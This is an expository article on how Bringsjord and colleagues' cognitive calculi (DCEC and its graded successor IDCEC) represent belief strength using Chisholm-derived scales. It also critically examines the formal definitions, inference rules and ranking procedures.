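# Representing uncertainty and belief strength in logicist cognitive calculi

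## Cognitive calculi and the need for graded belief

A cognitive calculus is a formal logic for reasoning about what agents perceive, believe, know, intend and ought to do. It has a formal language with an operator for each of these attitudes, and a set of inference schemata, which are rules for deriving new formulas from given ones. Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute have developed a family of such calculi, which they use largely in machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that follow moral principles. The best-known of these calculi in machine ethics is the deontic cognitive event calculus, or DCEC ("deontic" means concerning duty).

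In DCEC, an agent either believes a proposition or does not. Since 2017 the group has published several extensions that assign levels to beliefs, so that a robot can be certain of one thing and consider another likely. Much of AI uses probabilities to represent these differences. Whether levels can also do so in a system that bases every action on a proof depends a good deal on the details of the rules.

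### From percepts to actions

Textbooks describe an artificial agent as something that computes a function from percepts (sensor data) to actions. In logic-based AI, a theorem prover computes this function. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), software first turns the sensor data into formulas. The prover then derives further formulas from these and from the background axioms, written Γ, which contain whatever information the agent has about physics, other agents and its duties. When the prover derives a formula that stands for an action, other software translates it into motor commands.

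Cognitive calculi are attractive for ethics because every action comes with a proof that a person can read and a second program can check. The group's stated aim is a machine that engineers can formally verify will always act in accordance with a chosen ethical theory. This guarantee depends on accurate perception, because a proof that starts from a mistaken percept can be valid at every step and still lead the robot to the wrong action.

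Automated reasoning in cognitive calculi is also computationally difficult. No algorithm can decide in general whether a formula follows from others in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", and cognitive calculi are much more expressive. In *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues (2024) therefore stop the prover when it reaches a set time limit. In their three case studies, no run took more than three seconds on a laptop.

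### The language of DCEC

Every term in DCEC has a type, much as variables do in a programming language. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) lists the important types: agents, moments, events, action types such as eating, actions (events in which a particular agent carries out an action type), and fluents. A fluent is a state of the world that can change, such as a door being open.

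Fluents and events come from the event calculus, an older set of first-order axioms for reasoning about change that forms the core of DCEC. The formula happens(e, t) means that event e occurs at moment t, and holds(f, t) means that fluent f is the case at t. Events initiate some fluents and terminate others. If a robot opens a door at noon, the opening initiates the fluent "open", and the axioms let the prover conclude that the door is still open at one o'clock unless some event has terminated that fluent. According to *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), another theory of change, such as the situation calculus, could replace the event calculus.

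The operators for mental states extend this core. B(a, t, φ) means "agent a believes at time t that φ", where φ can be any formula. K, P and I work the same way for knowledge, perception and intention. Because φ may itself contain an operator, the language can express that John believes now that Mary perceived rain. Further operators cover desire, communication and common knowledge. Obligation takes a fourth argument. O(a, t, φ, χ) means that at time t, given φ, agent a ought to see to it that χ, where χ concerns an action happening or not happening. The operator includes the condition φ because the simpler "it ought to be that χ" of standard deontic logic leads to well-known contradictions.

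Cognitive calculi use special operators for belief and knowledge because ordinary predicates, though simpler, can lead to contradictions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate this with a murder case. Moe owns the knife. An agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, a prover could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent does know that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the premises. The group's prover, ShadowProver, prevents this by substituting a plain, opaque symbol for each formula that begins with an operator before calling a first-order prover. It alternates between these calls and applying the schemata for the operators.

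Those schemata alone define the operators, by specifying what one may infer to and from formulas containing them. Many logics of belief instead interpret "a believes φ" as "φ is true in every world a considers possible", but DCEC has no possible worlds. Adding grades to belief therefore requires new schemata, and one can judge the grades only by what those schemata let a prover conclude.

### A proof, and what a bad camera does to it

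Suppose a delivery robot r rolls toward a doorway and its camera detects a person standing there. Let "person" abbreviate the formula for "a person is in the doorway at t1", and "blocked" the formula for "the doorway is blocked". The proof is as follows.

1. P(r, t1, person). This comes from the camera.
2. K(r, t1, person). In DCEC perception yields knowledge.
3. B(r, t1, person). Knowledge yields belief.
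4. B(r, t1, person → blocked). This is among the background axioms.
5. B(r, t2, blocked), for any t2 no earlier than t1. This follows from lines 3 and 4 by deductive closure: an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs.

Closure is an idealization, since people do not believe all the consequences of their beliefs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede this, but defend the rule as a closer fit for deliberate agents such as organizations. Adding a schema that links duties to intentions extends the proof to action. Suppose the robot ought not to drive on at t3 if the doorway is blocked, and believes that it has this duty. Given line 5, the schema then yields the intention not to drive on.

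Suppose the camera mistakes a coat on a hook for a person. Line 1 enters the proof as before, and nothing in the notation marks it as doubtful. The error leads to more than a false belief, because DCEC also has a schema stating that if an agent knows φ, then φ. The prover can therefore derive from line 2 that a person is in the doorway.

A second sensor can make things worse by contradicting the first. If a laser scanner finds the doorway empty, the axioms gain P(r, t1, ¬person), where ¬ means "not", and the same steps that proved "person" now prove "¬person". In classical logic, any formula χ follows from this contradiction, a result called explosion. "Person" implies "person or χ", since a disjunction is true if either part is, and "¬person" rules out the first part, so χ must be true. The prover could therefore prove both that the robot ought to drive on and that it ought not to.

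*Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a smaller calculus that drops the step from perception to knowledge, so perception yields only belief. The contradiction is then confined to the robot's beliefs, and the prover can no longer derive that the doorway is both occupied and empty. However, the robot still believes every χ, by closure.

A designer who wants to avoid this with ungraded belief can tell the robot to trust one sensor completely, but then the robot will be fully convinced that a coat is a person whenever that sensor mistakes one for the other. Or the robot can withhold, which means believing neither "person" nor "¬person". In the example, withholding removes line 3, so the robot can no longer derive the duty to stop. The designer could rewrite the duty so that the robot may drive only if it believes the way is clear, but then it will stand still at every doorway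 where its sensors disagree.

The 2024 paper describes a real but harmless case of a robot stuck in this way. The group's robot, PERI.2, solves a puzzle in which picture clues determine where nine colored shapes go on a three-by-three grid. When Bringsjord and colleagues covered some of the clues with fog from a fog machine, the prover found no proof of where one of the shapes belonged, and the robot could not solve the puzzle.

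*Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2020) examines the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the following seconds the software relabeled her repeatedly, as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown, and each new label erased the record of her movement. The car began to brake 0.2 seconds before the collision. This software was not a cognitive calculus, and keeping the record of her path would have helped even without levels of belief. The paper sketches a remedy that keeps this record and also uses levels of belief. The case illustrates how badly a system can behave when each classification fully replaces the last one and none is treated as tentative.

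In the 2021 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues consider an adjudicator, an agent that receives reports from drones and other sensors and must decide what to believe. They call inconsistency among the reports "a virtual guarantee", and they allow for faulty sensors.

### Uncertain about what?

In the doorway example, the robot is uncertain about a fact, because it cannot tell whether a person is there. A robot may also know the facts but be unsure about outcomes. Giancola (2023), in *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents*, gives the example of a driver whose light has just turned green while a car on the left accelerates toward its red light. The other car might brake at the last second, but it will probably run the light, so the driver should wait despite having the right of way.

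Ungraded DCEC cannot express that "probably". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used it to automate the doctrine of double effect, which permits some actions with harmful side effects if, among other conditions, the benefits sufficiently outweigh the harm. Their formal version adds up the utilities of the fluents that an action initiates, subtracts those of the fluents that it terminates, and requires the total to exceed a threshold γ. The sum has no term for the chance that an effect fails to occur. In their trolley simulations, the switch always works and the trolley always moves as the axioms specify. They acknowledged that the formalization was "devoid of any mechanisms for handling uncertainty".

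The graded calculi handle uncertainty about facts and outcomes in the same way, since a belief about an outcome is a belief whose φ concerns a later time. They do not handle uncertainty about which moral theory is right. A robot might be sure that lying would spare someone pain but not know whether a utilitarian or a strict opponent of lying has the better view. In the method that Bringsjord and colleagues set out in 2021, the designers first select one or more ethical theories, and the framework itself commits to none. The grammar would permit a graded belief about an obligation, since φ can be any formula, but assigning a level to that belief does not provide a method for weighing one moral theory against another.

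### Probabilities, levels and defeasible reasoning

A probability is a real number between 0 and 1. The probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive possibilities holds is the sum of their probabilities. Using probabilities, a designer can multiply the chance of a harm by its size, and so compare a small risk of killing someone with a near-certain delay. In *Strength Factors*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that laypeople have difficulty with raw probabilities, and that precise numbers are hard to find for propositions such as "I believe that Jack believes φ". Giancola adds that drivers at an intersection do not compute frequencies over past cases. The objection about laypeople concerns how a machine should communicate with people more than how it should calculate. The group's 2017 system still uses probabilities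 where they are available.

A ranked level is a position on an ordered scale of belief strength. In the inductive deontic cognitive event calculus (IDCEC), the graded successor of DCEC, the belief operator has a superscript σ, a whole number from −5 to 5, so B²(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes φ at time t with strength level 2. These numbers only indicate rank. Level 4 is stronger than level 2, but not necessarily twice as strong, and two beliefs at level 2 do not add up to one at level 4. The ordering determines which of two conflicting beliefs is stronger, but it does not by itself determine what amount of weaker evidence would outweigh one strong report. Probability theory can be used to calculate that amount when the relevant probabilities are known.

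Defeasible reasoning can withdraw its conclusions when new information arrives. Ordinary deduction is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after one adds more. This is why the scanner's report could contradict "person" but could not remove it from the proof. The event calculus already gives DCEC a little defeasibility, since news that somebody closed the door cancels the conclusion that it is still open, but it does not resolve conflicts between percepts. Defeasibility and grading are separate ideas, and some logics retract conclusions without ranking them. The two work well together, though, because a ranking gives the reasoner a basis for choosing which conclusion to give up.

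### How the graded calculi developed

In their 2017 double-effect paper, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord announced that they were working on probabilistic versions of DCEC. *Strength Factors*, which mixes probability with proof, appeared at a workshop in Melbourne the same year. It assigns five levels to belief and takes their definitions from the epistemology of the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The paper calls itself a work in progress and covers only belief and perception.

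By 2020 the name IDCEC was in use. Giancola and colleagues applied the calculus, which they described as "nascent", to the Uber crash, with a scale that had grown to 13 values. The publication list of the RAIR Lab (2022), the group's laboratory at Rensselaer, also includes a 2020 paper titled "Ethical Reasoning for Autonomous Agents Under Uncertainty". The multi-agent version followed in 2021, with four levels that depend on what an adjudicator believes other agents believe. In 2022 members of the group returned to ethical decisions and asked how an agent with possibly inconsistent beliefs can maximize the likelihood that it fulfills an obligation. Their case study was the ditching of US Airways Flight 1549 in the Hudson River. By then they were calling the levels cognitive likelihoods.

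Giancola's May 2023 dissertation presented IDCEC in full, along with ShadowAdjudicator, a program that automatically searches for IDCEC proofs. The January 2024 paper gives the 11-value scale and some of the inference schemata, and refers readers to the dissertation for the rest.

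## The scales of belief strength

The levels in the graded calculi go back to the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1916–1999). Chisholm wanted to define knowledge as true belief with enough justification, but people ordinarily explain "justified" in terms of knowledge, which makes the definition circular. He therefore left "more reasonable than" undefined and used it to define every grade of justification.

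### Chisholm's ranking of attitudes

A person who considers a proposition can believe it, disbelieve it (believe its negation) or withhold judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm*, Chisholm's relation "more reasonable than" compares these attitudes for a given person at a given time. For example, believing that it is raining may be more reasonable than withholding judgment about whether it is, or than believing something else.

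One attitude is more reasonable than another if it better serves two aims: believing what is true and not believing what is false. Someone who withheld judgment about everything would never be wrong but would also miss every truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* gives the example of a small furry animal with a tail, seen from far away. Believing that it is a dog is more reasonable than believing that it is not, but withholding judgment is more reasonable than either.

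Chisholm assumed that the relation is transitive (if X is more reasonable than Y, and Y than Z, then X is more reasonable than Z) and asymmetric (if X is more reasonable than Y, then Y is not more reasonable than X). He also assumed that if withholding is not more reasonable than belief, then belief is more reasonable than disbelief. For instance, if agnosticism is not more reasonable than theism for someone, then theism is more reasonable than atheism for that person.

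### The five levels of 2017

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord adopted five of Chisholm's grades and numbered them. Chisholm left "more reasonable than" undefined, but they compute it from probabilities or features of proofs. In the definitions below, Bφ means that agent a believes φ at time t, and Wφ, short for ¬Bφ ∧ ¬B¬φ, means that a withholds φ. X ≻ Y means that X is more reasonable than Y for a at t. A superscript gives the level, so B³φ means that a believes φ at level 3.

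| Level | Name | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | not Wφ ≻ Bφ | Withholding φ is not more reasonable than believing it. |
| 2 | Some presumption in favor | Bφ ≻ B¬φ | Believing φ is more reasonable than disbelieving it. |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | Bφ ≻ Wφ | Believing φ is more reasonable than withholding it. |
| 4 | Evident | B³φ, and ∃ψ (Bψ ≻ Bφ → B⁵ψ) | φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and there is a ψ such that, if ψ is more reasonable to believe than φ, then ψ is certain. |
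| 5 | Certain | B³φ, and no ψ with Bψ ≻ Bφ | φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable to believe. |

"Beyond reasonable doubt" is a weaker standard here than in a criminal court, where jurors must find no other reasonable explanation of the facts. Chisholm's example is the belief that the President is in Washington today, held by someone who saw him there yesterday and knows he spends most of his time there. This person ought to believe it but does not know it, because only evident propositions can be known. Chisholm reserved certainty for propositions about how things appear to oneself and for some truths of logic and mathematics.

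Govindarajulu and Bringsjord prove that a belief at any level also has every lower level. A robot that is certain of φ thus also finds it acceptable. Besides transitivity and asymmetry, the proof uses four conditions:

- If a conjunction is more reasonable than X, so is each of its parts.
- If Bφ ≻ B¬φ, then Bφ ≻ ¬Bφ.
- There are no ties: for every φ, either Bφ ≻ B¬φ or B¬φ ≻ Bφ.
- Beliefs are consistent, in a sense that the paper states separately for each level.

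The steps are as follows.

1. Levels 4 and 5 imply level 3, because their definitions include it.
2. Level 5 implies level 4. If no belief is more reasonable than Bφ, then "if Bψ ≻ Bφ, then ψ is certain" is true of every ψ, because its first half is false.
3. Level 3 implies level 2. Suppose that Bφ ≻ Wφ but not Bφ ≻ B¬φ. Since there are no ties, B¬φ ≻ Bφ, and by transitivity B¬φ ≻ Wφ. Withholding φ is the same as withholding ¬φ, so both φ and ¬φ are at level 3, which consistency forbids.
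4. Level 2 implies level 1. Suppose that Bφ ≻ B¬φ but also Wφ ≻ Bφ. The second condition turns the first supposition into Bφ ≻ ¬Bφ. Since ¬Bφ is one part of the conjunction Wφ, the other supposition yields ¬Bφ ≻ Bφ. Asymmetry rules out having both.

### Problems in the 2017 definitions

The proof is valid, but several of the definitions and conditions behind it need repair. The printed definition of "evident" requires only that the conditional Bψ ≻ Bφ → B⁵ψ hold for some ψ. Every φ meets this requirement, because ψ can be φ itself. No belief is more reasonable than itself, so the conditional is true because its antecedent is false. Level 4 therefore coincides with level 3. Chisholm's 1977 definition, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has "for any" where the 2017 paper has "there is". Under Chisholm's wording, φ is evident only if every belief more reasonable than φ is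 certain, and step 2 of the proof still works.

Even with this correction, the top two levels depend on what else the agent believes. Suppose a robot's most reasonable belief is that its battery is charged, and that believing this is more reasonable than withholding. The belief is then certain by definition, even if the evidence for it is modest. If the robot then proves a theorem that is more reasonable to believe, the belief about the battery drops to level 4. If it also gains a third belief ranked between these two, the belief about the battery drops to level 3, although the robot has learned nothing new about its battery. Chisholm could assume that people always have some certain beliefs about how things appear to them. This fixes the top of the scale, but not whether other beliefs fall between the top and a given belief.

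The consistency condition is a more serious problem. It states that the background axioms Γ prove Bᵖφ *if and only if* they do not prove Bᵖ¬φ. The left-to-right direction sensibly stops an agent from believing both φ and ¬φ at the same level, but the right-to-left direction requires it to believe one of them. Suppose a robot is in front of a closed door and has no information about whether anyone is behind it. Unless its axioms prove that it is certain that nobody is there, they must prove that it is certain that somebody is. Because the condition also applies at level 5, the robot must be certain of every proposition or of its negation, so the scale no longer distinguishes degrees of belief. The right-to-left direction can be dropped, since the proof needs only the left-to-right direction, and only at level 3.

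The ban on ties is also too strong. An agent that considers a fair coin would have to find heads more reasonable to believe than not-heads, or the reverse. The 2017 scale has no level for evenly balanced evidence, and the ban rules one out.

Another problem is that the two lowest levels reverse Chisholm's order. He ranked "acceptable" above "some presumption in favor", his weakest grade. His example was the proposition that the Pope will be in Rome on a given day five years from now. Since the Pope is in Rome on most days, believing this is more reasonable than disbelieving it. But withholding is more reasonable still, so the proposition has some presumption in its favor without being acceptable. Step 4 of the 2017 proof rules out such cases by using the condition that Bφ ≻ B¬φ implies Bφ ≻ ¬Bφ. This condition assumes that whenever belief is more reasonable than disbelief, it is also more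 reasonable than not believing. The Pope example is a good reason to reject that assumption.

The same condition could eliminate the difference between levels 2 and 3. Another of the paper's conditions is that if ψ₁ ≻ φ₁ and ψ₂ ≻ φ₂, then ψ₁ ≻ φ₁ ∧ φ₂. Let φ be at level 2, so that Bφ ≻ ¬Bφ. As long as something is more reasonable than ¬B¬φ, it follows that Bφ ≻ ¬Bφ ∧ ¬B¬φ, which is the definition of level 3. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord clearly did not intend this. In their murder example, an investigator starts with some presumption that Alice is the killer and gets beyond reasonable doubt only on becoming certain that her gun did not change hands.

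Returning to Chisholm's order solves most of these problems. If "acceptable" ranks above "some presumption in favor", level 3 implies "acceptable" by asymmetry, and "acceptable" implies "some presumption" by Chisholm's principle about withholding. The proof then needs neither the ban on ties nor a separate consistency condition. Bφ ≻ B¬φ and B¬φ ≻ Bφ together contradict asymmetry, so two opposite beliefs can never both have some presumption in their favor, nor can they both reach any higher level. However, asymmetry rules out the 2017 solution to the lottery paradox on either ordering, because that solution has the agent believe one proposition at level 5 and its negation at level 2.

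### Four levels for an adjudicator

In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues redefined the levels for an adjudicator that relies on the beliefs of other agents. At level 1, the adjudicator believes that at least one other agent believes φ. Level 2 adds that believing φ is more reasonable than withholding it, and level 3 adds that believing φ is more reasonable than disbelieving it. At level 4, the adjudicator believes that every agent believes φ. The comparisons with withholding and disbelief were in the opposite order in the 2017 paper, so level 3 means something different in each paper.

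The swap is possible because reasonableness now depends on numbers of agents. Informally, φ is more reasonable than ψ if more agents believe φ, other things being equal. If five agents believe φ, six withhold and one disbelieves, believers outnumber disbelievers but not those who withhold. If three believe, one withholds and four disbelieve, believers outnumber those who withhold but not disbelievers. Since neither comparison implies the other, a designer can put them in either order, provided that the higher level explicitly includes the lower one.

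The formal definition, however, makes believing φ at least as reasonable as disbelieving it if, for every agent that disbelieves φ, there is an agent that believes φ. These believers need not be different, so one believer can match any number of disbelievers. The definition treats withholding the same way, so a single report that φ is enough to raise φ to level 3, and a single contrary report raises ¬φ to level 3 as well. To match the informal idea, the formula would have to require a different believer for each opponent, with at least one believer left over.

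### The eleven levels of IDCEC

Chisholm later extended his scale, which has thirteen grades in the third edition of *Theory of Knowledge*. Dębowski (1994) lists them in *Rodericka M. Chisholma Theory of Knowledge nareszcie po polsku*, a review of the book's Polish translation. Six are positive: certain, obvious, evident, beyond reasonable doubt, "epistemically in the clear" and probable. Six are negative, from "probable false" to "certainly false", and "counterbalanced" is at 0 between them. *Strength Factors* cites the third edition, although its five definitions match those of the second.

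*Novel Intensional Defeasible Reasoning for AI*, a 2022 workshop paper by Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, uses a scale of the same shape. It runs from −6 to 6, and its levels from 6 down to 0 are certain, evident, overwhelmingly likely, very likely, likely, more likely than not and counterbalanced. In the 2024 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues leave out "very likely" and its negative counterpart, which gives IDCEC the following eleven cognitive likelihoods.

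| Level | Name | Opposite level | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Certain | −5 | Certainly not |
| 4 | Evident | −4 | Evidently not |
| 3 | Overwhelmingly likely, or beyond reasonable doubt | −3 | Overwhelmingly unlikely, or beyond reasonable belief |
| 2 | Likely | −2 | Unlikely |
| 1 | More likely than not | −1 | More unlikely than not |
| 0 | Counterbalanced | 0 | Counterbalanced |

The top three levels keep their numbers and names from 2017, but the paper now treats each as a fixed value that corresponds to something in rational human thought, instead of defining it by comparing attitudes. Level 3, for example, is for what people ought to believe because it is beyond reasonable doubt, in the legal sense. With fixed values, the belief about the battery no longer moves down the scale when the robot learns some arithmetic. But a designer can no longer tell from the definitions when a belief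 deserves level 2 instead of level 1, and has to use the inference schemata and their own background axioms to decide.

Bringsjord and colleagues stress that these levels do not obey the axioms of probability. In probability theory, every theorem of elementary logic has probability 1. They deny that every such theorem has level 5, because infinitely many theorems are unfamiliar to people, who therefore cannot believe them. This is hard to reconcile with their weakest-link rule, which gives a conclusion the lowest level among its premises. A theorem of logic follows from any premises, so an agent with a single belief at level 5 can derive every theorem at level 5. Their denial therefore fits people better than an agent that reasons by these schemata.

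### Negative levels and the mirror rule

A negative level expresses disbelief. Giancola and colleagues describe negative values as "simply the negation of the corresponding positive value". This is ambiguous, because "it is unlikely that φ" differs from "it is not likely that φ". Heads on a fair coin, for example, is neither likely nor unlikely. The third case study in the 2024 paper resolves the ambiguity with a formula under which an adjudicator believes ¬φ at level σ if and only if it believes φ at level −σ. So finding φ unlikely (−2) is the same as finding ¬φ likely (2). Dębowski reports the same idea from Chisholm's third edition, where the negative grade of a proposition depends on the positive grade of its negation.

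The negative half of the scale is a matter of notation, because the mirror rule always lets one write a belief in φ at −2 as a belief in ¬φ at 2. The weakest-link rule of the 2024 paper accepts only premises with levels from 0 to 5, so an agent that finds φ unlikely must restate this as a positive belief in ¬φ before applying the rule.

The caption to the same paper's list of levels conflicts with this rule. It states, as a theorem of the underlying theory of likelihood, that if φ has level 5, then ¬φ has level 0 ("counterbalanced"). By the mirror rule, ¬φ should have level −5 ("certainly not"). The mirror rule also implies that if ¬φ has level 0, so does φ, so the agent would be certain of φ and also find the evidence for it evenly balanced.

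The caption's theorem makes sense on a scale that starts at 0, where 0 means "no support at all". It closely resembles the law that if φ has probability 1, then ¬φ has probability 0, although Bringsjord and colleagues present it as having no analog in probability theory. The mirror rule suits the eleven-level scale better because it agrees with the names of the levels. The IDCEC schemata printed in the paper don't include the mirror rule, which appears only in one adjudicator's background knowledge, so a designer who wants the rule has to add it.

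Adopting the mirror rule also means giving up the 2017 theorem for the scale as a whole. If a belief at level 5 also had every lower level, an agent certain of φ would believe φ at −5 as well and so, by the mirror rule, be certain of ¬φ. The 2017 levels are minimum strengths, so a belief that reaches one level also reaches those below it. With the mirror rule, a level must instead be the exact strength of a belief, and each proposition can have only one.

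The background knowledge in the case study also includes a rule that an agent believes φ at level 0 if it perceives neither φ nor ¬φ. A robot that has never looked through a doorway would therefore have the same level of belief about what is on the other side as a robot with two equally good, contradictory reports. The two robots should behave differently, since the uninformed one may only need to take a first look. Taken literally, the rule also assigns level 0 to a theorem that an agent has proved but not perceived.

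The mirror rule is doubtful as a description of how people think. It implies that if φ is more likely than ψ, then ¬φ is less likely than ¬ψ. Probability theory implies the same, but in *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, Fox and Levav found in several surveys that people violate this rule when they compare familiar events with unfamiliar ones. The finding is awkward for a scale that its designers base on human concepts of likelihood, although it is no reason for a robot to copy the mistake.

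### What an ordinal scale can express

Giancola describes likelihoods as qualities of uncertainty rather than quantities such as probabilities. The numerals only indicate rank, so replacing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100 would not change what any belief means. A rule that uses these levels is therefore consistent with the scale only if such a renumbering leaves its results unchanged.

Many useful rules pass the test because they depend only on which level is higher. A designer can require level 3 before a robot acts, let the stronger of two conflicting beliefs prevail, or give a conclusion the level of its weakest premise. The mirror rule also passes if the negative levels get matching new numbers, because it only flips the order around the midpoint.

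Sums, averages and products of belief levels are not meaningful, because the numbers given to the levels show only their order. Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two routes. On one it will likely (level 2) scratch a parcel, a harm of size 1. On the other it will more likely than not (level 1) break the parcel, a harm of size 3. Multiplying levels by harms gives 2 × 1 = 2 for the scratch and 1 × 3 = 3 for the break, so the robot should risk the scratch. If "likely" is numbered 4 instead of 2, the scratch comes to 4 and the robot should risk the break. The order of the levels is the same in both cases, so the robot cannot choose between the routes from the order alone. With probabilities, it could compute an answer that did not depend on how someone had numbered the levels.

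The group does not always observe this limit. In the 2024 case study, the adjudicator multiplies a low-altitude drone's level by ½ and the levels of a high-altitude drone and a radar by ¼, then takes the maximum. A radar belief at level 4, "evident", becomes level 1, "more likely than not". On the 2022 scale, "evident" is level 5, and a quarter of 5 is not a level. The result therefore depends on how the levels are numbered. A table assigning a level to each sensor's report would express the same policy without the arithmetic. The 2017 rule that an agent may combine beliefs only if they are at most two levels apart has a similar weakness, since adding a level in the middle of the scale changes which beliefs qualify.

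A scale can also have finer grades without using probabilities. In OSCAR, a reasoning program by the philosopher John Pollock, each statement's strength is a rational number from 0.0 to 1.0, and an argument that relies only on stronger statements can defeat a statement below 1.0. As Bringsjord and colleagues note, Pollock firmly rejected the probability calculus. OSCAR can always place a new belief between two others, whereas IDCEC has only five levels above the midpoint and must often treat unequal beliefs as equal. A robot using IDCEC might judge both a one-in-a-thousand and a one-in-a-million risk of injuring someone to be "overwhelmingly unlikely", and these levels would then give it no basis for preferring the safer action.

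## Ranking beliefs by probability, proof cost and distance from what is known

Before a program can assign a strength level to a belief, it needs a procedure for deciding which of two propositions is more reasonable. Chisholm's informal discussion does not provide one, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose one in *Strength Factors*. If both propositions have probabilities, the program compares those. Otherwise, it compares their proof costs from the background axioms, Γ. If Γ does not prove both, the program compares how much Γ would have to change to prove each.

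### The three clauses

In the table, the agent and the time are left out of the formulas.

| Clause | When it applies | φ ≻ ψ if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | φ and ψ both have probabilities | Pr(φ) > Pr(ψ) |
| Proof cost | At least one has no probability, and Γ proves both | ρ(φ) < ρ(ψ) |
| Distance | At least one has no probability, and Γ does not prove both | δ(Γ, φ) < δ(Γ, ψ) |

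The function Pr assigns probabilities only to first-order formulas, which contain no operators for belief or perception, and it need not assign one to every such formula. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave Pr unspecified and suggest taking it from an existing first-order probability logic. Probability is thus an optional input to the system. It was still optional in 2024, when Bringsjord and colleagues listed both probabilities and strength factors among the values their reasoners should be able to use.

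The cost function ρ assigns a positive number to each proof. It could measure the proof's length, the time the prover needs, the proof's depth relative to its breadth, or its number of distinct symbols. A proposition φ usually has many proofs, so ρ(φ) must be the cost of either the lowest-cost proof or the first one the prover finds.

The distance clause is for propositions that Γ does not prove. An agent could always "prove" such a φ by adding φ itself to Γ, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give two reasons against this. φ may contradict Γ, in which case the agent also has to remove something, and a simpler set of assumptions may be enough to derive φ. The agent therefore looks for a set Θ of formulas to add and a set Λ to remove. With a misprint corrected, the definition is:

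δ(Γ, φ) = the minimum of π(Γ, (Γ ∪ Θ) − Λ), over all Θ and Λ for which (Γ ∪ Θ) − Λ is consistent and proves φ.

The function π compares two sets of formulas. The paper calls it a similarity function, but since the agent minimizes it, it has to measure difference. It is meant to make "it rained last week" easier to accept than "the moon is made of cheese", even if both are false. One of the paper's suggestions is to use analogy, so that π is lower when a new formula's structure resembles that of formulas already in Γ.

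### The murder example

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate the distance clause with an investigator, s, who is certain that either Alice or Bob committed a murder at time t3, that the murder involved a gun, that whoever owned the gun at t3 is the murderer, and that Alice owned it at an earlier time, t0. Γ does not settle whether she still owned it at t3.

To prove that Alice is the murderer, s only has to add the assumption Θ₁, that the gun did not change hands between t0 and t3. To prove that she is not, s has to add a set of assumptions Θ₂ under which Bob became the owner, for instance because Alice sold him the gun. Θ₂ is more complex than Θ₁, so "Alice is the murderer" is closer to Γ than its negation, and s has some presumption in its favor (level 2).

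Suppose s then becomes certain that the gun did not change hands. Γ now proves that s believes Alice to be the murderer, so the distance to this belief is 0. To withhold, s would have to believe neither that Alice is the murderer nor that she is not. Γ proves neither of these conditions, so withholding would require a change to Γ. Believing is therefore more reasonable than withholding, and Alice's guilt is beyond reasonable doubt (level 3).

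These results match common sense, but the first assumes that Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the only additions allowed, which is not part of the definition of δ. Without this assumption, s could add "Alice is the murderer" or "Bob is the murderer". If there was only one murderer, either statement settles whether Alice is guilty, and the two are equally long. A π that counts symbols would therefore make Alice's guilt and her innocence equally distant, and the presumption would be lost. To restore it, the designer would have to make π assign a higher value to a bare accusation than to an explanation involving the gun, and so build into π the judgments of plausibility that the ranking was meant to produce.

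The final level is also in doubt. Since s is certain of every premise, the 2017 version of the weakest-link rule puts Alice's guilt at level 5. However, the premises take fewer steps to prove than the conclusion. If ρ measures proof length, the proof-cost clause makes the premises more reasonable to believe than Alice's guilt, so by definition her guilt cannot be certain.

### From propositions to beliefs

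The definitions of the levels compare attitudes. Level 2, for example, requires Bφ ≻ B¬φ. But Pr assigns probabilities only to formulas without operators, so Bφ cannot have one. If the definitions are read literally, the probability clause therefore never helps to determine a level.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord nonetheless use it for this purpose. In a fair lottery with a trillion tickets, a given ticket is less likely to win than to lose, and they conclude that the agent has some presumption that it will lose. This step requires a principle linking propositions to beliefs, such as Bφ ≻ Bψ if and only if φ ≻ ψ, but the paper does not state one.

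Even with this bridge, probabilities yield only a coarse ranking of beliefs. A proposition with probability 0.51 reaches level 2, because its negation has probability 0.49. The proposition that a given ticket will lose, with probability 1 − 10⁻¹², also reaches level 2. Probability alone cannot raise a belief above level 2, because levels 3 to 5 all require a comparison with withholding. Withholding φ does not mean believing some other proposition, so the bridge gives the program no probability to compare. A delivery robot would have the same presumption that a doorway is clear whether the probability was 51 percent or nearly 100 percent.

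A designer could add a threshold, so that belief is more reasonable than withholding it if the probability exceeds, say, 0.95. This would distinguish the two doorways, but it would undo the paper's solution to the lottery paradox. The agent is certain, at level 5, that some ticket will win, and it also believes that every ticket will lose. It avoids contradiction only because it cannot combine beliefs more than two levels apart. The threshold would raise "this ticket will lose" to level 3 for each ticket, and "every ticket will lose" would rise to level 3 as well. The agent could then combine this with its certainty that some ticket will win and derive a contradiction.

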